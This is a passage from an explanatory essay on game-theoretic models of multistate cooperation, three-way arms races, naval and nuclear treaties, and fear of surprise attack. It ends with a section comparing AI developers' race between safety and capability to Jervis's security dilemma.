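The large state raises the chance of cooperation above the 68 per cent found among equals only if the others' trust in it exceeds about 70 per cent. If they trust it no more than they trust one another, its size makes cooperation less likely, because the others cannot make up for its defection.

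Kydd applies the theory to Western Europe in the first decade of the Cold War, when the United States wanted its allies to accept the recovery and rearmament of West Germany. He argues that American efforts to reassure the Europeans are essential to explaining their cooperation. After the French parliament rejected a plan for a joint European army in 1954, West Germany rearmed as a member of NATO.

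This is a more hopeful example than the American missile defences, because one commitment could ease several fears at once. An American presence in Europe protected France against both the Soviet Union and a revived Germany. Because the commitment also addressed Western Europeans' fear of American withdrawal, it is difficult to tell which reassurance mattered most. In Kydd's many-state model, states act on the trust they already have, so the model can show how much trust a large state needs but not how it could earn that trust.

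A leading state's size may also affect how many partners it seeks. In a model by the political scientist Randall Stone and co-authors, a large leading state forms a small group whose members contribute a lot, while a less dominant one forms a broader group whose members contribute little. Trust would hold the smaller group together more easily, but more states would be left outside, unsure of its purpose.

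### If every state could see the others' intentions

In the first example, a peaceful state among ten never cooperates, because it sees only a 39 per cent chance that the other nine are all trustworthy. If all ten could see one another's intentions, it could cooperate in those 39 per cent of cases. In the other 61 per cent, it would know that at least one state was greedy, and cooperation would still fail unless the group could do without any greedy state or restrain it.

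In Yoder and Cohen's model, if the patron already knew whether a prospective ally was a supporter, the ally would not have to fight to prove its loyalty. In Trager's model, a protégé that could see both the target's resolve and the third party's would demand only what the target would concede, and there would be no war.

However, some states would become less safe. If Healey was right that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, Western Europe could have been safe even if the United States would probably not have retaliated. If Soviet leaders had been able to see that it would not, Europe would have lost the protection that their doubt provided. A patron could likewise identify allies that would abandon it and refuse to protect them, and their rivals would know it.

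The security trilemma would also remain, since a later American government could use interceptors built against North Korea to weaken China's ability to retaliate.

A group that can succeed without all its members would also have a free-rider problem. If ten peaceful states can see that eight of them are enough, each may hope to be one of the two that avoid the expense.

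## Agreements to stop arming among three or more states

Free-riding is a particular problem for agreements to stop arming, because a state that keeps arming gains most once its rivals have stopped. In a two-state race, an agreement is worthless to one side if the other ignores it. Among three or more states, some may still gain from an agreement to stop even if another stays out and keeps arming, and the outsider may gain even more.

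### A race among three states

*Multilateral Arms Races* (Zagare, 2021) models an arms race among three states, each of which sees the other two as possible enemies. Each state either arms or refrains, and its payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of the others refrain.

| | Both others refrain | One other refrains | Neither refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for refraining** | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
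| **Payoff for arming** | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

In every column, a state's payoff is higher by 1/3 if it arms than if it refrains. All three states therefore arm and get 0, although each would have got 1 if all had refrained. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement between two of the states has the same weakness. Suppose state A will arm whatever happens. If B and C both refrain, each gets 1/3, compared with 0 if both armed. But either can get 2/3 by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. Their restraint also helps A more than it helps them, since it raises A's payoff from 0 to 4/3. In a race between two states, there is no third state to gain in this way.

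The states would get these payoffs if not arming saved a state 1 unit and each armed state took 2/3 of a unit from each unarmed one. A state that doesn't arm while both others do saves 1 and loses 4/3, which leaves it with −1/3. A state that arms alone saves nothing but takes 2/3 from each of the other two, which gives it 4/3.

### Are there really three-state races?

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that three-state treaties were unnecessary because there had never been a three-state arms race. He thought that apparent three-state races were always collections of races between pairs.

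Zagare rejects this claim, but his payoffs can be split into three two-state games. In each pair, a state saves half a unit by not arming, and an armed state takes two thirds of a unit from an unarmed one. In Zagare's game, however, each state makes one choice that applies to both rivals. If states could choose separately for each rival, B and C could disarm towards each other and each gain half a unit whatever A did, and A would gain nothing from this.

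Huntington's view therefore fits weapons that can threaten only one rival, such as guns fixed on one border, but it fits warships and long-range missiles poorly, because a state that gives these up for the sake of one rival can no longer use them against the others.

Zagare cites two replies from historians of arms races. D. C. Watt pointed to the naval race among Britain, the United States and Japan that ended in 1922. Colin Gray pointed to the early 1890s, when Britain was building against France and Russia, and France also had to consider Italy and Germany. Britain then aimed to have a navy as strong as the next two combined, so it makes no sense to treat its competition with them as two separate races.

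A more recent example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States left it in August 2019, citing Russian violations. Zagare thinks it left mainly because China, which had not signed, was building up such missiles while the treaty kept the United States from deploying its own in Asia.

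### What stronger defence changes

A defensive advantage reduces what armed states can take from unarmed ones. It raises the payoffs for refraining while others arm (1/3 and −1/3 in the table) and lowers the payoffs for arming while others refrain (4/3 and 2/3). The payoffs do not change when all three states make the same choice.

Whether this ends the dilemma depends on how much those payoffs change. A state that arms gives up the 1 unit it would have saved, but it gains from each unarmed rival and avoids a loss to each armed one. With two rivals, arming is worthwhile if more than half a unit is at stake with each.

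| | Gain from each unarmed rival | Loss to each armed rival | Benefit of arming if both others refrain | Benefit of arming if both others arm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagare's payoffs | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Slightly stronger defence | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Defence that cuts gains more than losses | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.40 | Stag hunt |
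| Much stronger defence | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 | All refrain |

A modest improvement in defence reduces the gain from arming but does not remove it, so all three states still arm. A large improvement makes not arming each state's best choice whatever the others do. The stag hunt lies between these cases, when an attacker would gain less than half a unit from each victim but each victim would lose more than half a unit. This is plausible because wars destroy much of what they are fought over.

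In the table's stag hunt, a state should refrain if it thinks each of the others is more than 67 per cent likely to refrain. Reassuring signals could therefore help in that game, but not in the two prisoner's dilemmas if the states chose only once.

More rivals make the problem harder, because one army can threaten all of them. Among *n* states, not arming is a state's best choice whatever the others do only if the amount at stake with each rival is below 1/(*n* − 1). The same threshold determined whether a buildup among *n* states would stop.

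### How many states have to agree

Zagare also derives his payoffs from the benefits of restraint, such as lower tension and a smaller risk of war. Each state that refrains gives up 1 unit of payoff and creates *r* units of benefit, which all *n* states share equally whether or not they refrain. In his example, *r* is 2.

If *m* states refrain, the total benefit is *rm* and each state's share is *rm*/*n*. A state that arms keeps its whole share, while a state that refrains gets *rm*/*n* − 1. If nobody refrains, everybody gets 0. A group of *m* states therefore gains by refraining together, even if all the others arm, when *rm*/*n* is greater than 1, or

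*m* > *n*/*r*.

A subgroup that meets this condition is a cooperative coalition. In *Anarchy, Altruism and Cooperation*, Schofield (1985) derives the same condition by asking when restraint maximises a group's combined payoff.

With three states and *r* at 2, *m* must be more than 1.5, so two states can gain by refraining from arming even if the third arms. If *r* were below 1.5, no pair could. With ten states and *r* at 2, *m* must be more than 5, so a coalition needs at least six members.

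| States that refrain, out of ten | Payoff to each of them | Payoff to each state that arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | – |

Members are still tempted to leave when the condition is met. If one of six members starts arming, its payoff rises from 0.2 to 1.0, a gain of 0.8, compared with a gain of one third in the three-state game.

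Holding *r* at 2 also makes the weapons less dangerous as the number of states grows. In the military interpretation, each armed state takes 0.67 from each unarmed one when there are three states, but only 0.2 when there are ten. If armed states could still take 0.67, nine of the ten would have to refrain from arming before any of them gained. Stronger defence therefore makes smaller coalitions worthwhile, even when it is too weak to end the arms race.

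A binding vote would also solve the problem. Zagare cites the political scientist Russell Hardin's result that, with more than two players, a majority prefers restraint by everyone to any other outcome, except in a few special cases. In the three-state game, two states would vote for restraint by everyone over an outcome in which the third arms alone, whereas the same vote between two states would be a tie. But no international body can enforce such a vote on the great powers.

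### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments from the 1970s mostly found that people cooperate less in larger groups. Zagare reports that players in an anonymous three-person prisoner's dilemma cooperated significantly less often than players in two-person games. Henry Hamburger, Melvin Guyer and John Fox found in 1975 that cooperation fell as they added players, and Fox and Guyer found the same in 1978.

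A 1976 experiment by Phillip Bonacich and three colleagues complicates this finding. Cooperation was more frequent in larger groups when each player's gain from everyone cooperating instead of defecting rose faster than the number of players. The researchers concluded that there was "no simple relation between group size and cooperation".

In Zagare's model, each state's gain from universal restraint is *r* − 1. If *r* stays at 2, that gain is 1 whether there are three states or ten, so the experiments suggest that ten states would cooperate less. But some kinds of restraint benefit every state fully, however many there are. Ending atmospheric nuclear tests, for instance, spares everyone the fallout. Suppose each state's restraint is worth two thirds of a unit to every state, including itself, and still costs 1. Each state's gain from universal restraint then rises from 1 with three states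 to 5.7 with ten, faster than the number of states, and any two states would gain by restraining themselves even if no others did.

This may help explain why more than a hundred countries could agree to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 while three cannot agree on warheads. Zagare thinks agreements among many states are most likely when the shared benefit is large or when states give up almost nothing by showing restraint. His examples of the second case are the treaties on Antarctica (1959) and the seabed (1971). Such treaties are weak evidence that many states can end an arms race, because few governments much wanted to put weapons in the places they cover.

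### Paying the others to join

Schofield (1975), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Olson's Game of Collective Action*, argued that a coalition above the minimum size must grow until it includes everyone. The existing members gain more from each newcomer's restraint than the newcomer loses, so they can compensate it for joining and still be better off.

In the three-state game, B and C get 1/3 each by refraining while A gets 4/3 by arming, for a total of 2. If A also refrained, the total would be 3. Zagare gives the example of an offer that gives A 5/3 and leaves B and C with 2/3 each. Any division that gives A more than 4/3 and less than 7/3 could make all three better off.

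The same method works in theory with ten states. Suppose six founding states refrain from arming and pay the other four to join one at a time. Each newcomer gives up 0.8 by joining, so the founders must pay it at least that much. If they pay exactly 0.8, each newcomer ends up with 1.8 and each founder with about 0.47.

Given those figures, the coalition might never form. Every state would rather be a newcomer than a founder, but if they all wait for an offer, nobody will make one. Zagare suggests that a shock might bring the first members together, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 drew some Western and Middle Eastern states closer.

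Payments also move the temptation to cheat from one state to another. If B and C pay A only while it refrains from arming, A has no reason to arm, because it gets 5/3 by refraining and 4/3 by arming. But B now gets 2/3 by refraining, and until the others react it could get 4/3 by arming and stopping its payments. Its gain from cheating is 2/3, twice what it would be if all three refrained without payments.

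Schofield later had his own doubts. In his 1985 article he pointed out that a coalition cannot forbid its members to leave, and that the only way to punish a deserter within the game is to defect too. Whether the others would do so depends on how many remain. If one of six members leaves, the remaining five get 0 by refraining and would lose nothing by arming together. If one of ten leaves, the remaining nine still get 0.8 each by refraining, so the deserter can expect them to keep refraining. As a coalition grows, it therefore benefits its members more but is less able to threaten a deserter.

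One solution is for members to commit in advance to punishing deserters, even at a loss to themselves. Another comes from the political theorist Michael Taylor, whose work Schofield reviews. If the game repeats, each state can refrain from arming on the condition that enough others do the same. An agreement among ten states could then hold if each believed that its own desertion would end the agreement. The states would have to notice a desertion quickly and abandon the agreement rather than continue without the deserter.

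Schofield also assumes that states can compensate one another with something that works like money. In arms negotiations they usually use ships, bases or promises, which are harder to divide than money and may be harder to take back.

### When one state is much larger

A large state can start a coalition without waiting for partners. Suppose there are three states and *r* is 2, but one state receives 60 per cent of all benefits and the others 20 per cent each. The large state gains 1.2 from its own restraint and gives up 1, so it refrains from arming even if the others arm. Each small state then gains 0.4 without restraining itself. Either would lose 0.6 by joining, but its restraint would be worth 1.2 to the large state, which could therefore compensate both small states and still benefit.

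The large state would have more trouble threatening them, because rearming if they refused to join would mean giving up its own gain of 0.2. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) finds this problem in a model of repeated cooperation in which a leading state chooses its partners and how much effort to demand. The larger the leader, the less believable its threat to stop contributing when a small partner cheats.

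This weakness, together with the leader's wish for more effort, explains why larger leaders end up with smaller coalitions. In simulations with many small states, Stone and colleagues held the total size of the other states at 2 and increased the leader's size from 0.65 to 1. The effort the leader demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, while the combined size of its partners fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

Leaders in the model can respond by shutting non-contributors out of the benefits or by building institutions that detect cheating sooner. Exclusion is difficult in arms control, since a country that keeps building warships benefits from its rivals' smaller fleets, and the rivals cannot prevent this. Faster detection is more practical, and Stone and colleagues find that it allows both more members and greater effort.

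However, a leading military power probably would not often gain by being the only state to refrain from arming. Such restraint benefits a country only if its rivals' arms cannot do it much harm, so starting a coalition this way works best for a state that is already safe.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

Zagare compares Schofield's argument with the naval conferences held between the world wars. In Washington in 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt in building capital ships, the largest warships. He also proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap ships until their fleets were in the ratio 5:5:3. Britain quickly backed the plan. Japan held out for 10:10:7, which would have given it 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60.

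Japan accepted the lower ratio after two concessions. It could keep a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and scrap an older and smaller one, the *Settsu*, in its place. The United States and Britain also promised not to fortify bases in parts of the Pacific, which gave Japan more security. This looks like the process Schofield described, in which two states agree and then offer the third something in return for joining.

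Japan's reasons fit the theory less well. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese delegation, saw that if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. If the Americans would not have done so without Japan, Japan had no chance to free-ride. It had to choose between restraint by all three states and a race among them, and the concessions affected only how good a bargain it got.

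Japan might also have done badly in an arms race. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) argues that arms control usually reflects an existing willingness to limit arms, and that a state's capacity to produce weapons matters greatly. If Japan could not have kept up with American shipyards, it would have needed little persuasion to accept limits.

The treaty did not limit cruisers and other smaller warships, so the navies began to compete in cruisers instead. The three powers met in Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to these ships. The United States and Britain agreed that they should have equal strength but not on how to measure it, since there was no obvious way to compare large cruisers with small ones. No coalition formed, and Japan, in the words of a historian Zagare quotes, stood by "observing and profiting from the dissension".

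In Zagare's account, the United States and Britain found a formula for comparing cruisers in 1929 and then made concessions to Japan at the London conference of 1930. According to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, however, the American president and his Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, looked for a technical "yardstick" but never produced one, and the search distracted them from the political dispute. The two accounts agree that there was a treaty but not on how the United States and Britain came to terms, which is the step the theory most needs to explain.

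The London treaty also included limits that did not bind all the major naval powers. All five powers agreed not to replace capital ships between 1931 and 1936, with an exception for some French and Italian ships (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The limits on smaller warships bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. Like members of a cooperative coalition, those three evidently thought the limits worth having even though France and Italy remained free to build such ships.

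In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty system, and the treaties expired two years later. The three conferences Zagare discusses are consistent with the idea that agreement between two leading states makes a wider agreement possible. But they involved the same three navies within a decade, and they do not support the idea that a coalition will last once everyone has joined.

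### The United States, Russia and China since 2019

In 2019 the first Trump administration began pressing for a nuclear treaty that would include both Russia and China. The following year it made extending New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, conditional on progress towards a three-way agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. China refused to take part, and at talks in Vienna in June 2020 American officials put Chinese flags in front of empty seats.

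In September 2025, with New START due to expire the following February, Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. Russia said it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

Schofield's argument recommends the opposite sequence. The United States and Russia already had a treaty, which they could have kept while looking for a way to bring China in. In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio (2026) argued for a different approach, saying that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023 and that an agreement that ignored China's buildup would leave the United States and its allies less safe.

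Rubio's second reason fits Zagare's model. Two states can safely refrain from arming while a third arms, but only if the third cannot do them much harm. China's arsenal was small when New START took effect in 2011. Even in 2015 it had only about 250 warheads, less than half of today's number. The American government now seems to think that a two-state agreement is no longer worthwhile, though the Russian offer suggests that Russia still thought it was.

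The model assumes that the states are equal, which fits this case poorly. *What comes after New START?* (2026), from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, puts the American stockpile at 3,700 warheads and the Russian one at 4,300. If the United States, Russia and China all stopped building today, China would be left far behind. Its refusal might be free-riding, but it might also be an objection to the terms. Chinese officials have long said that the two larger powers should cut first.

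In November 2026, President Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A cut of that size would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China has now. But Russia would still have 4,300, so the United States could not safely agree unless Russia made cuts too.

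The United States could also offer to limit its missile defences. China and Russia could easily overwhelm the 44 interceptors that now protect it from long-range missiles, but they worry about what may follow, so a technology meant for defence makes an agreement harder to reach. In 2025 Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a planned shield against all missile attacks that would include interceptors in space. CISAC judges that he would probably have to offer to limit it, or at least be considerably open about it, to interest China and Russia in an agreement. A 2019 American policy document ruled out any limits on defences against smaller nuclear powers.

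On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) commits their countries to "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits or timetable. Xi's own statement did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may mean China's position is softening.

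The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the United States, Russia and China have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, and that no negotiations on limits are under way. It recommends that all five freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia work on a successor to New START. A freeze would be simple to describe, but China would have to accept its present inferiority, at least for a time.

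*From declaration to feasibility*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, discusses steps that would require less of China. China, Russia and the United States could all warn one another before launching missiles. Russia already does this with the United States and, under a separate agreement, with China. A more ambitious step would be for each country to promise to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers, the former New START limit. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it fills all its launchers.

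China might accept such a limit because it would give up very little. The limit could still be useful to the United States and Russia, which would otherwise have to guess how far China's buildup will go. It would not stop any of the three from putting more warheads on each missile, and without inspections each would have to trust the other two to comply.

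## First strikes when there are several actors, some of them unknown

Even if each country were limited to 700 launchers, a government could still fear that a rival might destroy its launchers before it could use them. That fear can lead to a pre-emptive strike, an attack a state makes because it expects to be attacked.

### Fear of surprise between two players

The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two players who both prefer peace could grow so suspicious of each other's intentions, from small initial doubts, that they attack (*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, 1958). In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

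In Schelling's example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being attacked by surprise −0.5. Each player also has a known chance, *P*, of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. Against such an opponent, waiting is worth 1 − 1.5*P* and attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.5*P*, so waiting is better if *P* is below one half.

In this model, neither player chooses to attack if both chances are below one half and both players know it. If either chance is above one half, both attack at once. Suspicion therefore does not build up gradually. Schelling gets a gradual spiral if the players instead act from nervousness, each becoming more likely to shoot as it becomes more frightened. He also gets one with rational players whose imperfect warning systems may lead them to attack on a false alarm.

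In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) defines the "critical risk" as the chance of an enemy strike above which striking first is the better choice. It equals a / (a + b), where a is how much better peace is than a successful surprise attack, and b is how much better it is to strike at the same time as the enemy than to wait and suffer the first blow. With Schelling's numbers, the critical risk is 50 per cent.

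Forces that can survive a first strike can raise the critical risk for both sides. Suppose state A moves its missiles to submarines. A surprise attack on A is now worth only 0.1 to B, and A would lose only 0.1 from one. B's critical risk rises to 64 per cent and A's to 83 per cent.

Some weapons increase the incentive to strike first. Ellsberg's example is a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have added little to American retaliation, because the Soviet Union could have destroyed most of them in a surprise attack. But they would have made an American first strike more effective, which would have given both governments more reason to strike early.

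### How more weapons can make peace harder to keep

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, study two players who choose between peace and attack in each period until one attacks. More weapons on both sides make war worse for everyone, including a player that strikes first. If both players know exactly what peace is worth, and each knows that the other knows, peace can last whenever it is worth more than a surprise attack, so more weapons on both sides always help to keep the peace.

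The result changes if each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of what peace is worth. A player whose estimate is on the line between peace and attack must allow for the possibility that its opponent's estimate is just below the line and that the opponent will attack. When the players are equally strong, peace lasts only if each would choose it against an opponent with a 50 per cent chance of attacking. In Ellsberg's terms, the critical risk must be above 50 per cent. As in Acharya and Ramsay's model of talk, this remains true even when the estimates are almost exact.

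The illustration below sets the value of lasting peace at 100.

| Weapons on each side | Surprise attack | Both attack at once | Suffering a surprise attack | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 80 | 50 | 40 | 67% |
| More | 75 | 40 | 5 | 42% |
| Very many | 10 | 5 | 0 | 95% |

Peace can last in all three rows with complete information, but it fails in the middle row with uncertainty. The extra weapons there make launching a surprise attack slightly less attractive but suffering one far worse, so each player has more reason to strike first out of fear.

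Chassang and Padró i Miquel use this pattern to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have prevented direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The model is consistent with both cases, but they do not test it against data on either.

Defences that survive a first strike address the source of the problem, the low payoff for suffering a surprise attack. If they raised that payoff from 5 to 30 in the middle row, the critical risk would rise to 71 per cent and peace could last.

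A shield also protects its owner from retaliation, which makes starting a war less risky. A second paper by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008), was prompted by the American decision in 2002 to deploy missile defences. It examines the case where only one of two equal countries has a shield. With complete information, the shield always makes peace harder to keep. With uncertainty, it can make peace easier to keep, but less often when governments care a lot about the future.

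Under their formula, this condition can be demanding. Suppose a country loses 10 more by suffering a surprise attack than by attacking at the same time as its enemy. The shield adds 1 to its owner's payoff in each period of open war and reduces an enemy's payoff from a surprise attack by 1. When both countries value the next period half as much as the present one, the shield helps to keep the peace if it adds more than 1.1 to its owner's payoff when the enemy strikes first. If they value the next period 90 per cent as much, it must add more than 9.9.

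The abstract of *Defensive Weapons and Star Wars* reports a similar danger when only one country has a shield, but no effect on peace when both do. Allies who help only the victim of a first strike avoid the problem, as long as they can tell who struck first.

Outside intervention can also reduce the fear of surprise attack. Peacekeepers who arrive late make war more likely when information is complete, because they shorten the punishment an attacker would face. Under uncertainty, however, they may prevent war by limiting what a victim can lose. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that intervention works best in this way when the victim of a first strike would otherwise keep falling further behind.

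### Several threatened players

Small risks from several rivals add up, and a strike on one rival leaves the others in place, so what other threatened states do may matter a great deal.

Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, studies threatened players who can disable some raiders before the raiders attack. The players differ in how attractive they are as targets, and each acts for itself. Konrad finds that the fewest raids occur when the least attractive target acts first and the most attractive acts last. According to Dam (2026), *First Attack, Final Offensive*, all the players in Konrad's model know who the attackers and defenders are, and the attackers do not retaliate.

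A small example with these features shows why the order matters. One raider will attack a rich state, and another will attack a poor one. If only one raider is left, it will attack the rich state. A state loses 100 if it is raided, and each state can disable one raider at a loss of 10.

If the poor state moves first, it disables one raider to save itself. The rich state then disables the other, and there are no raids.

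If the rich state moves first, it does nothing, because disabling one raider would make the poor state safe and leave it no reason to disable the other, which would attack the rich state anyway. The poor state then disables one raider to protect itself, and the other raids the rich state. Together, the two states could have disabled both raiders for 20 and saved 100.

Acting separately is even worse when there are three raiders. Neither state can save itself by disabling one raider, whatever the order, so neither tries and both are raided. By acting together, they could have disabled two raiders and spared the poor state.

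Good defences have a mixed effect here. Suppose only the poor state has them, and they reduce its loss from a raid to 5. It will no longer give up 10 to disable a raider, so the rich state suffers a raid even when the poor state moves first. If both states have such defences, neither has any reason to strike first, and each loses only 5.

### When a bystander does not know whether it is next

A state that sees an attack on its neighbour may not know whether it is a target too. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, model one attacker and two possible victims. Only the attacker knows how much it would gain from conquering each, but everyone knows which it values more, and it attacks that one first. Each victim would do better to surrender than to fight alone, but better still to fight alongside the other.

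Che and colleagues argue that an attacker can conquer two victims in turn only because the second cannot tell whether the first attack is just a local quarrel. If the second victim knew it was next, it would join the fight. Their example is Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which Russia presented as a special case eight years before it invaded the rest of Ukraine.

Suppose a victim loses 100 from being conquered and 10 from fighting, and the attacker has a 40 per cent chance of beating the two victims together. The bystander then loses 50 on average by joining the fight, so it joins only if it thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to be next. If the attacker's possible gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it loses *c* by attacking either victim, the chance that the bystander is next is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*).

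When *c* is 0.2, that chance is 67 per cent, and the bystander joins. When *c* is 0.5, it is 33 per cent, and the bystander may stay out, which leads the first victim to surrender. Joint resistance is also a stable outcome in this case. A higher cost of attack makes attacks rarer, but it also makes any attack that happens look more like a special case.

Defences can overcome this if they help the victims win together. If the attacker's chance of beating both fell to 20 per cent, the bystander would lose only 30 on average by joining, and a 33 per cent chance of being next would be enough to persuade it. But Che and colleagues find that with more than two possible victims, protecting the later ones can make a victim in the middle less willing to defend the first.

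### Actors nobody has seen

All of these models have a fixed list of players. Dam asks what changes if no actor can be sure it knows of every other actor. The paper takes its title from the "Dark Forest" argument that a civilisation should immediately strike any other it detects. Liu Cixin's 2008 novel made this argument famous. The same question can arise on computer networks open to unknown agents.

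In the model, an actor has located one other actor and must choose to strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. The first actor keeps to that choice for a set number of steps. It wants to survive as long as possible, measured by the number of steps at whose start it still exists. Actors it has not seen may attack it, help it, or strike the actor it has located, and they may respond to what it does.

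Dam's main example has three steps, and a known aggressor will attack in the second and third. In each step, the deciding actor has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if nobody attacks it. The aggressor's attack succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the deciding actor's strike succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

With no unseen actors, the actor is certain to be present for the first step and has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the second, whatever it does. If it does nothing, its chance of reaching the third is less than 1 per cent, and it reaches 1.91 steps on average. If it strikes, that chance is 73 per cent and the average is 2.63 steps, a gain of 0.72.

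But an unseen actor might destroy the aggressor anyway. Unseen actors might then help the deciding actor if it had held back and attack it if it had struck. In the extreme case, holding back is better by almost 0.9 steps. If *w* is the chance of that case, striking has the higher expected value only if 0.72(1 − *w*) is greater than 0.9*w*, so *w* must be below about 0.445.

Striking is therefore sure to remain the better choice only if the chance that any unseen actor intervenes is at most about 0.445. Above that level, some beliefs about what unseen actors would do favour holding back, while others still favour striking. If unseen actors would act the same way whatever the deciding actor did, they could not make striking the worse choice in this example, however likely they were to intervene.

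The threshold also depends on whether unseen actors can help.

| Number of later steps | Threshold if unseen actors may help | Threshold if they cannot help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The steep fall in the middle column comes from assuming that a helper could make survival in each step almost certain, so an actor that gave up this help by striking would lose a great deal over 200 steps. If help could raise the chance of surviving each step to only 95 per cent, Dam's formula would give a threshold of about 0.30 instead of 0.039. Dam assumes that helpers may exist but does not model why they would help.

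A distant actor needs time to learn of a strike and respond, and this delay raises the threshold. With six later steps, the threshold is 0.398 if a response can arrive in the first of them, 0.525 if none can arrive before the third, and 0.768 if none can arrive before the fifth. But the deciding actor cannot be certain that it knows of every nearby actor. Dam proves that if a response can arrive in the first later step, the threshold is below one half for every course, including collaboration.

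Unseen enemies can also make striking safer. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the striker to a weak enemy, which attacks it first and usually fails. A strong enemy that can attack only once then thinks the striker is less likely to still be there, and attacks someone else. The striker can expect to survive 4.87 of the seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

Dam recommends neither striking nor restraint, and does not estimate how likely it is that unseen actors exist. The result does not apply to an actor that knows every other course would destroy it. The result is most useful for checking arguments for striking first that consider only the known enemy.

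Defences that can survive the known enemy's attack weaken those arguments further. The table below repeats the first example with better defences.

| Chance that the aggressor's attack succeeds | Expected steps after striking | Expected steps after doing neither | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.63 | 1.91 | 0.445 |
| 50% | 2.67 | 2.31 | 0.288 |
| 20% | 2.69 | 2.55 | 0.139 |

With the best defences in the table, striking first gains only 0.15 steps, and a 14 per cent chance of outside intervention is enough to make the case for it doubtful. This assumes that the defences do nothing against unseen attackers. If they worked against those too, provoking one would be less dangerous, and the threshold would not fall as far.

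## Do safety measures act like defensive arms among AI developers?

Developers, the organisations that build the most capable AI systems, face a dilemma similar to that of armed states. Each may rush for fear that a rival will get ahead, and if rushing makes a serious accident more likely, all of them become less safe. States can ease their dilemma with arms that protect them without threatening anyone. A developer's closest equivalent may be a safety measure, which is work that lowers the chance that an AI system causes serious harm, whether or not it slows the developer down.

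### Four worlds for safety and capability

Alex Ray tries out this comparison in a short online post, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Ray treats capability, the ability to take powerful actions with AI, as offence, and safety as defence. The offence-defence balance then depends on whether an organisation gains more on its rivals by investing heavily in capability or in safety, and distinguishability depends on whether outsiders can see which it is investing in. These two variables give four possible worlds, as in Jervis's original table.

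| | Capability brings the advantage | Safety brings the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell safety work from capability work** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma remains, but developers may avoid conflict |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma. Others get a warning and can negotiate or respond | Doubly stable |

Ray thinks AI development is in the top left cell, if the comparison holds at all. Both halves of that judgement are plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Researchers also often use similar methods and experiments for safety and capability, so an outsider who sees the work may not know which it is for.

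Ray questions the right-hand column, finding it hard to imagine safety itself bringing an advantage. A reputation for safety could attract staff, partners and public support, but a developer could get those just by seeming safe. Ray also calls the analogy weak and doubts that it offers much strategic insight.

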